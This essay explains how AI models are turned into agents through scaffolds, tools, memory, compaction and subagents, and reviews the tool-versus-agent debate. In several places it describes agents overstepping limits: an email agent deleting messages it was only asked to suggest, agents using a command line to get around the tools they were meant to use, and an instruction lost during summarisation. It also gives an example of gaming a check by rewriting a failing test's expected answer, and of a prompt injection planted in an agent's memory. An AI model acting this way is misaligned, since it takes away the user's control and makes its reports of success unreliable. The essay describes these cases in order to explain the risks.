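# "Unhobbling" AI systems: giving models tools, memory and autonomy, and the safeguards this requires

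## What "unhobbling" means

Unhobbling means making changes that let an AI model use abilities it already has, rather than making the model bigger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the word in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He compared the way people had been using language models for maths to making someone answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind. Almost anyone would do better with a scratchpad and some time. Similarly, when users began asking the models to write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called "chain of thought", the same models could solve much harder problems.

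To see what Aschenbrenner was counting, it helps to know how developers make these models. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The result is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but all it does is continue text, so a question may get an answer or may just get more questions. Aschenbrenner defined unhobbling as algorithmic improvement "beyond just training better base models", often at a fraction of the cost of that first training. His list has six items:

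- Reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With human feedback, the scores come from people's preferences. This step turned base models into usable chatbots.
- Chain of thought.
- Scaffolding, which is software that calls the model several times for one problem, for example once to draft a plan, again to propose solutions and again to criticise them.
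- Tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code.
- Context length. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. It grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- Later training. OpenAI kept training GPT-4 after its release, and its scores rose on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule.

An online summary of the essay, *situational awareness summarized part 1*, calls unhobbling a "catchall term", which seems right. Chain of thought, scaffolding and tools can work without changing the model, but the two kinds of further training change it, and a much longer context window usually requires changing it too.

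Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 were still held back in five obvious ways. They had no long-term memory. They could not use a computer, apart from a few narrow tools. They mostly did not think before answering, so asking one for an essay was like asking a person to write down their stream of consciousness. They could manage only short exchanges, and could not work on a task for a week and return the finished result. They knew nothing about the user's company or job. He forecast that fixing these problems would turn chatbots into something like remote coworkers by 2027. Developers have since worked on all five, and commercial agents now have memory, browsers and control of a computer.

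### From chatbot to agent

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, which is just a model and a text box, to tidy an inbox. The user pastes in forty subject lines, and the chatbot suggests which newsletters to delete and points out an invoice that looks unpaid. Three of the five 2024 limits apply even to this small job. The chatbot cannot open the mailbox, it has not been told that the user's employer keeps invoices for seven years, and next week it will have no record of the conversation. But the worst it can do is give bad advice, which the user can ignore.

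Now a developer puts the same model in a scaffold, which has come to mean the software around a model that calls it repeatedly, runs its tools and keeps its state. This scaffold has tools for searching, reading, labelling, archiving and deleting mail. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, to archive a message. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model then writes its next request. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes actions through tools, in a loop, towards a goal. The model may be identical to the one in the chat window, but its errors can now cause emails to go missing.

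A scaffold is also called a "harness" or "wrapper". Some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand (the instructions, the tool definitions) and "harness" for the software that then runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a good reason for using a single term: in practice, the software keeps rebuilding and extending the instructions and tool definitions as it runs, so the two phases overlap.

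Elicitation, a term used by people who test models, means getting a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools, a better scaffold or further training. Suppose a tester builds a benchmark of 200 mailboxes and the inbox agent files 60% of the messages correctly. The tester now knows that the model can do at least that well, but a better search tool might raise the figure to 80% with no change to the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark for general assistants, points to the same problem in the work of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of task an agent can complete, measured in human working time. It treats its results as lower bounds, even though its staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two of the models.

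### Capability, autonomy and authority

An agent's capability, autonomy and authority can vary separately, though people often confuse them. Capability is what the agent can do. Autonomy is how far it works without a person deciding or approving its steps. Authority is what the user or owner has permitted it to do.

The inbox agent's capability depends on the model and the tools. With a working delete tool, it can empty the mailbox. Its designer decides how much autonomy it has, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define five levels by the user's role, and the model and tools can be the same at all five. As an operator, the user sorts the mail and asks the agent for help with particular threads. As a collaborator, the user splits the work with the agent, perhaps keeping the messages from clients. As a consultant, the user answers questions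 about preferences while the agent plans. As an approver, the user signs off on actions, and as an observer, the user only watches.

An agent can also have a lot of autonomy and still be able to do very little. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, finds that most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on those shows that an agent could work alone, but whether people let it depends on how they set it up and use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore examines how much autonomy people grant.

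Authority is the hardest of the three to define. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives some threads and deletes a few messages. Emily checks and finds that the deleted messages were promotions, so she has lost nothing important. The agent's judgement about the emails was fine, but it did something she had not asked for. On this view, being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it, and whether the agent has overstepped does not depend on whether harm follows.

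In ordinary software, access rules mostly determine what an account can do, such as whether it can delete files. But agents get much of their authority from written instructions, which are often vague. "Tidy my inbox", for example, doesn't specify whether the agent may delete emails or unsubscribe from a newsletter, which sends a message to a stranger. A developer can tell the agent that it is only an adviser, but this does not reliably prevent it from acting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model instructed to act as a research analyst, which may still be able to put together a valid order to a stockbroker. The instruction may steer what the model proposes, but an enforceable limit requires a separate system that checks each proposed action against what the owner has allowed.

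An agent's autonomy is also separate from its authority. An inbox agent could run unattended all night with permission only to add labels, while another could have permission to delete anything but stop to ask before every deletion. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposed governance framework, rates what an agent can do on one scale and the autonomy its owner allows on another, with the first rating informing the second but not determining it.

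### Whether the ability was there already

Hobbling a horse means tying its legs together, and removing the hobble lets it run as it could before. The metaphor fits the inbox agent's search tool well, because the model could already judge an email and the tool lets it find one. It fits large-scale reinforcement learning less well. Developers now use this method to train models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and code, and researchers disagree about whether the training brings out existing abilities or creates new ones.

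Much of the argument turns on a measure with the name pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c are right, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time looks hopeless at k = 1, but at k = 64 it has about a 73% chance of at least one success. So researchers take problems that a model solves after reinforcement learning and give the base model many attempts at them. If it gets there eventually, the ability was present and the training made it reliable. If it never does, the training may have added something.

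Some results fit the metaphor well. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) set only the first two tokens of a base model's answers, using a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". Accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The cue works because of what follows that word in the training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the data for a late stage of training and retrained the model, opening with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. Separately, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school-level maths problems that a base model got wrong and its trained version got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29.

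The evidence is less clear on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of that gain. Letting the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5%. The base model therefore still wrote almost all the text. But the trained model had to choose the tokens at those few points, and each choice altered everything written after it, so I would not take this as proof that the base model already had the whole ability.

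The evidence for new ability comes mostly from tasks in which steps build on one another. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a search tool on questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds. Out of 100 test questions, the trained agent solved five that the untrained one had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost one that the untrained one had solved. On pure maths, which the training did not cover, it gained three problems and lost three. Chance alone could roughly account for changes of that size, so the search result is suggestive at best.

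Two other experiments give a much clearer result. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model had no full success in 128 attempts at a family of programming puzzles, but solved the whole family after reinforcement learning in stages. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe controlled everything the model had ever seen by training a small one from scratch on a made-up grammar, with rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. On the 32 hardest, the starting model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge several steps into one, going straight from "bae" to "a", though the first stage of training had taught only the single steps.

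A made-up grammar is very different from office work, but the experiment shows that this kind of training can build new procedures from parts a model already had. Short training on familiar maths seems mainly to make existing solutions more likely. Aschenbrenner partly expected this, writing in a footnote that long projects would require "a new kind of training", since the internet holds very few records of someone's complete reasoning over a month of work.

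In common use, "unhobbling" covers both adding scaffolds or tools to a model and training it with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anyone with access to a model can add a scaffold or a tool, so the model's useful abilities can grow after its developer has finished testing it. Large-scale reinforcement learning requires access to the model's internals and a lot of computing power, and whoever does it can test the result before release.

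The remaining questions for the inbox assistant are how much more it can do with tools, memory and hours to work than the same model could in a chat window, and which safeguards still work once it can act on the mailbox.

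## How tools, memory and longer working time are added to a model

Many scaffolds have public code, which shows how they turn a model into an agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, about four million lines in total. Four come from companies that also make models: Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and Mistral Vibe (Mistral). The other seven are open-source projects. Ten of the eleven can write software themselves. The exception is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people reach through WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services.

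Source code is good evidence of what developers have built, and it can show that a description of a tool is false. OpenCode, one of the open-source agents, tells the model that its editing tool will return an error if the model hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the code.

The study of eleven agents is poor evidence of how much each part helps. Mini-SWE-Agent has a core of about 100 lines and Codex has about 1.1 million, yet their developers reported similar scores on a standard programming benchmark (over 74% and 69%). Those scores came from different models at different times, and the researchers didn't run the agents on a shared set of tasks, so only controlled comparisons can show what each part contributes. The Claude Code findings are also harder to check than the others because they are based on a copy of the code that circulated in March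 2026, not an official release.

### The loop

All eleven agents run some version of the same loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's version:

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and of what the agent may do there, and the user's request.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a tool call.
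3. If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold runs it and adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Whatever it seems to remember is text that the scaffold has sent again.

Suppose a developer types, "The late-fee test expects 14 days and gets 13. Please fix it." The agent can fix this in four turns, where each turn is one call to the model. The bug is invented, but the token counts below come from a sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to Claude Code. In that session, the context window holds about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything: 4,200 of core instructions, 2,120 of the user's preferences and project notes, 680 of notes from earlier sessions, and 850 of details about the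 computer and the available tools and skills.

| Turn | What the context window holds | Tokens sent | What the model writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Start-up material and the request | 7,900 | A call to read the file that calculates late fees |
| 2 | All of that, plus the file (2,400 tokens) | 10,300 | An edit that makes the function count the last day |
| 3 | All of that, plus the edit (400) | 10,700 | A call to run the tests |
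| 4 | All of that, plus the test results (1,200) | 11,900 | A message explaining the fix |

The fourth reply contains no tool call, so the loop stops. With the closing message, the conversation is now about 12,300 tokens long, but the scaffold has sent the model about 40,800, because every turn repeats everything before it. If the start-up material is S tokens and each turn adds a tokens, n turns send

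nS + a·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With S = 7,900 and a = 1,500, a job of 100 turns sends about 8.2 million. Providers keep the cost down with prompt caching, which means reusing the computation for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed. As Bolin explains, the cost of running the model then grows roughly in proportion to the conversation, not to its square. But caching does nothing for the context window. At 1,500 tokens a turn, the 200,000-token window in Anthropic's example would be full after about 130 turns.

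An agent runs in a loop, so the rules for stopping that loop largely determine how long it can work. Pi, an agent with a deliberately small core, has no limit on turns. Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default, and Hermes, another open-source agent, after 90. Mini-SWE-Agent has limits on steps, spending and time. Some scaffolds also detect when an agent is repeating itself. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, while OpenCode asks the user what to do after three.

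Models with longer working time are no longer limited to short exchanges, as they were in 2024, but their errors can accumulate between human checks. An inbox agent that misidentifies newsletters can repeat the mistake across hundreds of messages in one run.

Scaffolds also act on the model's text exactly as written. If a reply hits its length limit, Pi runs none of the tool calls in it, because a call that has been cut short can still look valid. For example, a request to delete "invoices/2019/drafts" that was cut off after "invoices" would become a request to delete the whole invoices folder.

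### Written reasoning

Chain of thought started as a prompting technique. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length without being prompted to. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more computation while working on the task (researchers call this test-time compute). It also keeps intermediate results in the context window for later steps to use. In the late-fee example, the model might work through what the function returns for a bill due on 1 March before it edits anything.

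The scaffold sets how much reasoning the model does. Claude Code can give the model a budget of reasoning tokens, and Codex has effort levels from "minimal" to "ultra". The scaffold also controls what happens to the reasoning afterwards. Codex sends it back to the model on the next turn in encrypted form, next to a short readable summary. Gemini CLI leaves it out of the saved history. Someone who reads the log later can therefore see what the agent did, but may find only a summary of its reasoning, or no record of it at all.

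With reasoning, a model no longer has to give the first answer it generates. Reasoning can't supply facts the model lacks, a limit that *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), attributes to all prompting techniques. Reasoning alone also has no effect on the world, but it makes longer and more complicated sequences of actions possible in an agent. Choosing the "ultra" level in Codex also makes the model hand parts of the task to other agents automatically.

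### Tools

Two research projects set the pattern for giving models tools. ReAct, from 2022, had a model alternate between writing a line of reasoning and taking an action, such as a search, whose result was inserted before the next line. The loop in all eleven agents descends from it. Toolformer, from 2023, trained a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The model inserted tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers then trained it on the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict.

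Today's models mostly call tools by filling in structured forms, a method OpenAI made popular in 2023 as "function calling". Each form, or tool schema, has a name, a description and a list of parameters. Codex's main tool, for example, is named "shell", is described as running a command and returning its output, and has parameters that include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

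Without a shared standard, developers would have to write a separate connection between each scaffold and each email provider, calendar and database. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an outside service to offer its list of tools to any compatible agent. Eight of the eleven agents support MCP.

The drawback is that tool descriptions take up room in the context window. The official MCP server for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offers 44 tools. In the simplest design, the scaffold sends all 44 descriptions on every turn. Claude Code, Codex and Hermes can now hold back the full descriptions until the model searches for a tool.

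The main alternative is a command line, a single tool that runs typed commands. The model has already learned from its training data how to use thousands of ordinary programs this way. Mini-SWE-Agent offers no other tool. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds on a six-step GitHub job, which included changing a file and proposing the change to the project's owners. Two scaffolds had no MCP support and completed every run from the command line.

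The setup of that experiment also shows that a tool list can be a poor guide to what an agent can do. To test MCP by itself, the researchers had to remove the GitHub login from the agents' command line. Otherwise an agent could have used the command line to do the job, and agents often did ignore the interface they were supposed to use. Similarly, removing an inbox agent's delete tool achieves little if the agent can also reach the mailbox from a command line.

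Restrictions can have similar gaps. Codex runs its own shell tool inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. But as Bolin notes, the sandbox doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

Developers use screenshots for programs that offer neither an MCP server nor a command line. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a click at certain coordinates or text to type, and the scaffold carries this out and takes another screenshot. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and found that they sometimes finished tasks with commands or file edits instead of using windows and buttons.

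Tools remove the limit on computer use that models had in 2024. They also give an agent most of its direct power over the world. A tool for reading mail exposes private information, a tool for sending mail lets the agent affect other people, and control of the screen gives it access to every website where the user is logged in, including a bank's.

### Memory

Developers deal with the limited context window in three main ways: they let the agent look things up when it needs them, they save notes in files, and they shorten the conversation.

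The best-known way to look things up is to split documents into passages, convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and add the passages closest to the user's question to the prompt. All eleven agents instead search code for exact words and file names, as a programmer would. Barbaste and colleagues suggest this is because code changes from minute to minute, so a stored index soon goes out of date, and because code already has a precise structure to search. For past conversations, OpenClaw searches by both meaning and keyword, while Hermes uses only keywords by default.

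Notes are usually plain text files. Many projects have a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where people write lasting instructions such as how to run the tests. Claude Code also keeps a file of its own notes from earlier sessions. At the start of each new session, the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first.

The agents differ most in who controls these notes. In Codex, a background process extracts facts from recent sessions, and a second agent without network access merges them into the stored memory without needing a person's approval. Gemini CLI's background process puts its suggestions in an inbox for the user to review, although the model can also edit the memory files directly. Hermes goes further and writes new instructions for itself based on tasks it has completed.

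Notes let an agent carry what it knows about the user's project or company from one session to the next. But a mistake in the notes can affect every later session. So can a prompt injection, an instruction meant to divert the agent from its user's task and hidden in material the agent reads. If an inbox agent saves "always forward invoices to this address" from a malicious email, the instruction may stay in its notes long after the user has deleted the email. Hermes scans new memories for text that looks like an injection.

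The third method, compaction, shortens the conversation. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold asks a model to summarise the conversation so far and carries on from the summary. Seven of the eleven agents do this automatically at a set point. Claude Code does it when about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain. Gemini CLI does it once the history takes up half the window, and keeps the most recent 30% word for word.

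When a model summarizes a long conversation, it may leave out one of the user's instructions. This can happen in the 90-line sample agent that Barbaste and colleagues provide for developers to copy. At about 120,000 tokens, the agent asks the model for a summary that preserves "decisions and unresolved issues", then keeps only its opening system message, the summary and the last 30% of the messages. The user's original request is the second message, so in a long conversation it survives only if the summary includes it. Suppose the request was "Sort out my old newsletters, but don't delete anything until I've checked." The second half is neither a decision nor an unresolved issue, so the model could easily omit it while following the instructions for the summary. The agent would then go on sorting newsletters without the rule about deleting them. One of the incidents that users reported in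 2026, involving a real inbox, appears to have started this way.

Some designs reduce the danger. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary, and Hermes always keeps the first three messages. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md file after compaction, but anything the user typed in the chat becomes part of the summary. Important rules are therefore safer in the file.

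A milder method is to drop old tool results and leave the messages unchanged. According to its documentation, OpenClaw removes old results from what the model sees but keeps the full history on disk. The saved history helps anyone who later investigates what went wrong, but it doesn't help an agent that needed the missing result during the task.

Compaction lets an agent work far beyond the size of its context window, but late in a long task the agent may be acting on a summary of what its user asked for.

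### Plans, checks and subagents

Long tasks also need organisation, so Codex gives the model a tool for keeping a to-do list. The four agents from model makers all have a planning mode, in which the agent can read files but can't change the project until the user accepts its plan. This gives the user a chance to catch misunderstandings early.

Scaffolds can check a model's work after it makes a change. Aider, one of the oldest coding agents, looks for errors after each edit and sends any it finds back to the model, up to three times by default. If a model using Hermes has changed code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the code works, Hermes rejects the answer and continues the loop. OpenHands, another open-source agent, can have a second model read the record of a finished run and decide whether to send the agent back to work.

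Passing an automatic check shows only that the work meets the condition the check measures. In the late-fee example, the model could also make the test pass by changing the expected answer from 14 days to 13. Claude Code's instructions include a section that forbids the model from weakening a failing check to pass it, but when the researchers examined the code, only Anthropic's internal versions used that section.

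Automatic checks also replace some human review. An agent that can find and fix its own errors has less reason to stop and ask, so it can do much more before anyone sees the result.

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Nine of the eleven support subagents, though Pi does so only through an add-on. The main benefit is that each subagent has a fresh context window. In Anthropic's sample session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files about a problem and returns a 420-token answer, so the files take up no space in the main conversation. Subagents can also work at the same time. Codex can start one for each row of a spreadsheet, which would suit a job like checking 300 suppliers' addresses.

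Instructions can also get lost here. A Claude Code subagent usually gets the project's CLAUDE.md file, but not the conversation. The main agent's model writes the subagent's task, so if the user said in the chat to leave the billing system alone, the subagent receives that instruction only if the model passes it on.

Scaffolds differ in how they restrict subagents. Hermes gives a subagent no tools that its parent lacks. By default, it runs at most three subagents at once, and these can't start others. In Claude Code, a subagent working in the background can't ask the user for permission, so the scaffold blocks any action that would need it. Pi's add-on lets subagents start further subagents, with no limit on the number of levels.

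Leaving out the subagent tool doesn't necessarily prevent any of this. The basic agent that Pan and colleagues built has only a command line, and it starts subagents by running another copy of itself. Any agent with a command line and permission to run a model can do the same.

### Training a model in its scaffold

Developers can add all these parts to a model that was not trained with them, but increasingly they train the model with the parts in place. A developer gives the model a task with a checkable result, such as making a failing test pass, lets it run the loop with real tools, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the runs that succeed. Guo and colleagues describe how this kind of training is building planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model itself.

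Source code gives only indirect evidence of this training, because the scaffold a user installs doesn't contain it. For example, OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models an editing tool modelled on the one in Codex and gives other companies' models a different one, probably because models edit more reliably in a format they were trained on.

The instructions in Codex have also become shorter. Those for GPT-5.2 told the agent not to fix unrelated bugs and not to commit changes (record them in the project's official history), but those for GPT-5.6 contain neither rule. Barbaste and colleagues think developers drop rules like these once models follow them without being told. That is plausible for the rule about unrelated bugs, but OpenAI may have become more willing to let the agent commit changes. Mistral certainly did, since it removed a similar ban from its own agent and now tells the model how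 to commit. The code alone can't show which explanation is right for Codex.

For more serious matters, developers already rely on training. None of the eleven sets of instructions tells the model to refuse harmful requests.

After this kind of training, a model no longer has to work out unfamiliar tools from their descriptions or depend on detailed instructions for every stage of a long job. A model that has learned to use a command line well can also use one in any scaffold, including one whose developer has left out the limits that were there during training. Habits learned in training are harder to inspect than written rules. Users could once find OpenAI's rule on committing code without permission in Codex's instructions, but with GPT-5.6 they have to test the agent to find out what it will do.

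## Theory: why a scaffold adds power and why agency adds risk

Much of what a scaffold does is call the model, save the reply and call again. It isn't obvious why such a simple routine should help a model that can already do advanced maths, or why a developer couldn't train the routine into the model and drop the scaffold. A proof from October 2026 bears on both questions. The arguments about risk are older, because philosophers and AI researchers were debating whether to let an AI act long before anyone had a useful agent to test. Theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not how often real agents go wrong, and the assumptions used in a theorem may not hold for an agent that handles someone's email.

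### Finding a route

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses a map of one-way streets as a simple picture of reasoning. The points on the map are stages in solving a problem, and the streets are valid steps between them. Suppose a model can look at the map and answer only whether a street runs directly from one point to another. Finding out whether any route leads from the start to the goal then requires combining many of the model's answers, which a scaffold can do by keeping a list of the points it has visited.

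Suppose there are five points, A to E, with streets A→B, A→C, C→A, C→D and D→E, and the scaffold has to find out whether there is a route from A to E. It starts with A on its list. In each round, it queries the model on whether there is a street from each point reached in the previous round (the frontier) to each point not yet on the list.

| Round | Frontier | Questions to the model | Streets found | Visited afterwards |
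| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A→B? A→C? A→D? A→E? | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | B→D? B→E? C→D? C→E? | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | D→E? | D→E | A, B, C, D, E |

After nine questions E is on the list, so the answer is yes. The scaffold skips the street from C back to A because A is already on the list, and this keeps it from looping. For a route from E to A, the model would answer "no" four times, the frontier would be empty, and the scaffold would stop and report that there is no route. With N points, this procedure (breadth-first search) needs at most N² questions and about 3N bits of memory.

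Without the scaffold, the model is given the whole map and must answer in one pass. This is easy with five points. Getting the answer right for maps of every size is harder, because a route can have any number of steps, while a language model has a fixed number of layers and therefore a fixed number of stages of computation for each token.

The proof compares two classes of problem:

- TC0 contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. The circuit may get wider as the input grows, within limits, and its parts can take majority votes. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, whatever a language model computes in one pass falls in this class.
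- NL contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, enough to keep its place in the input, if it guesses correctly whenever it has a choice. Finding a route through one-way streets is among the hardest of them, in the sense that a fixed-depth circuit for it would yield fixed-depth circuits for everything in NL.

Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems in NL lie outside TC0. If they are right, no model of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer the route question correctly for every map in one pass. However, even a trivial model can answer every question it receives from the scaffold.

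This result still holds if the model writes a short chain of thought. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the map's size, there are few enough possible chains for a fixed-depth circuit to check them all in parallel. With a long enough chain, the model can list the points it has visited and do the search itself. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a modern reasoning model, which may write many thousands of tokens before it answers, needs the scaffold. It also concerns the hardest maps, and a model might do well on typical ones.

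### Training the scaffold into the model

Gai and colleagues developed the theorem after trying to train a scaffold's routine into models. They put a small model in a scaffold, recorded the whole process, and trained a "student" of the same size on the records. In one task, the model had to push a box to a target on a five-by-five grid. The scaffold kept a queue of positions and explored the most promising first, considering only the two moves that the model rated most likely. The model and scaffold together solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set with longer solutions. After training on the records, a student that started as a copy of the original model did about as well as the original had without a scaffold. More records and longer training barely helped.

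The gap shrank when the student had more capacity. With the queue, larger students cut it from 65 percentage points to 13 but never closed it. With a different scaffold, which undid moves when the puzzle began to look unsolvable, the largest students overtook the smaller model with its scaffold. Longer reasoning helped too. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model that had learned to write out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well without a scaffold as with one, while models that wrote out far fewer steps fell far behind.

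The researchers found a similar pattern on competition maths. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved about 31% of the problems in a single attempt. With the largest version of the scaffold, the model wrote 64 separate solutions, then merged them in groups of four until one was left. This took 85 calls and raised accuracy to 43.6%. A student of the same size levelled off at about 36%, and letting training adjust more of its parameters added only 2.2 points. Switching to a student with four billion parameters closed the gap.

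These results fit the theorem, but they don't prove that it explains the gap, since larger models also learn more easily. The researchers had also turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so the model was not at its best without the scaffold. QED-Nano, a stronger model that specialises in mathematical proofs, gained less. It showed no clear improvement with scaffolds of five to seven calls. It improved with 40 calls, but the record of one run was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the context window available for training a student model. A scaffold can keep its working on disk and show the model one piece at a time, which gives it an advantage even over a model that could in principle do the whole search in writing.

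Developers can therefore train some of a scaffold's benefit into a model, especially if the routine is simple or the next model is bigger. But they can also put the new model in a scaffold. Tests that keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold give a better idea of how much a scaffold helps in everyday work.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. If the scaffold checks every step and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. In general, with error rate e, a share c of errors corrected and n steps, it is

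(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

With the same checking, the longest job that the agent completes at least half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. Checks that only slightly improve the success rate on a short task can therefore make a long task feasible.

Real errors often come in groups, though. An inbox agent might misunderstand its instructions in one run out of 100 and misfile every message in that run, but otherwise make no mistakes. It would still handle 99% of messages correctly on average. Its chance of getting through 100 messages without an error would be 99% instead of 37%, but each failure would affect the whole mailbox. The formula can also be too optimistic, because an agent that saves a wrong fact in its notes at step 10 is more likely to make mistakes at steps 20 and 30.

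Shared errors also weaken the checks. If one check catches 90% of errors, a second check that misses errors independently of the first could raise the total to 99%. But if the second reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may miss the same errors and add nothing. For a related reason, Gai and colleagues left the hardest problems out of their tests of QED-Nano. The model almost never wrote a correct proof for them, so the scaffold would have had mostly wrong proofs to merge.

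Correcting a mistake also requires being able to undo it. In the box puzzle, the scaffold can undo a move without penalty and try again. An inbox agent can redraft a reply any number of times before sending it, but a check that finds a mistake after the email is sent comes too late.

### Tool AI and the pressure to let it act

One way to avoid such mistakes is to have the AI recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a review of an organisation that worked on AI risk. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can ask for another route or ignore them all. An agent would start with the same calculation but then carry out the best-scoring action itself.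 Karnofsky noted that programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can choose to display the result instead of executing it.

*Tools versus agents*, a later post about this distinction, shows why displaying plans first might matter. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. A person who sees both plans before either is carried out can reject the first.

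The essayist Gwern answered Karnofsky partly on economic grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Suppose an AI needs one minute to sort a batch of emails and its user needs nine minutes to approve the result. Even an infinitely fast AI would only cut the job from ten minutes to nine, whereas dropping the approval would cut it to one. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the delay and eventually for more of the mistakes. Gwern gives the example of chess played by human-computer teams. The humans once improved the computer's play by choosing among its suggestions, but from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

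Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which outside tools to use. It can also do everything a tool AI can by giving an answer and taking no other action, so it should never perform worse, provided it has learned when not to act. Gwern does not think human review makes a tool AI safe, because the summary of a plan may leave out its main drawback and people check less as they come to trust the system.

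In Karnofsky's defence, this argument is about performance, and an agent that matches a tool on every task may still do more damage when it fails. Commercial pressure is a reason to expect that people will build agents, but that doesn't mean they should. Karnofsky had considered that people might launch agents to get ahead of rivals, and thought the remedy was security measures to stop them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) also supports the tool side. It questions the habit of picturing very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, and offers a collection of AI services as the alternative.

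Keeping an AI a tool is hard, however. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described writing programs that answer a question, then giving the reliable ones power to act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky had suggested something similar for data collection, with the AI skipping human review of particular steps once those steps had proved dependable.

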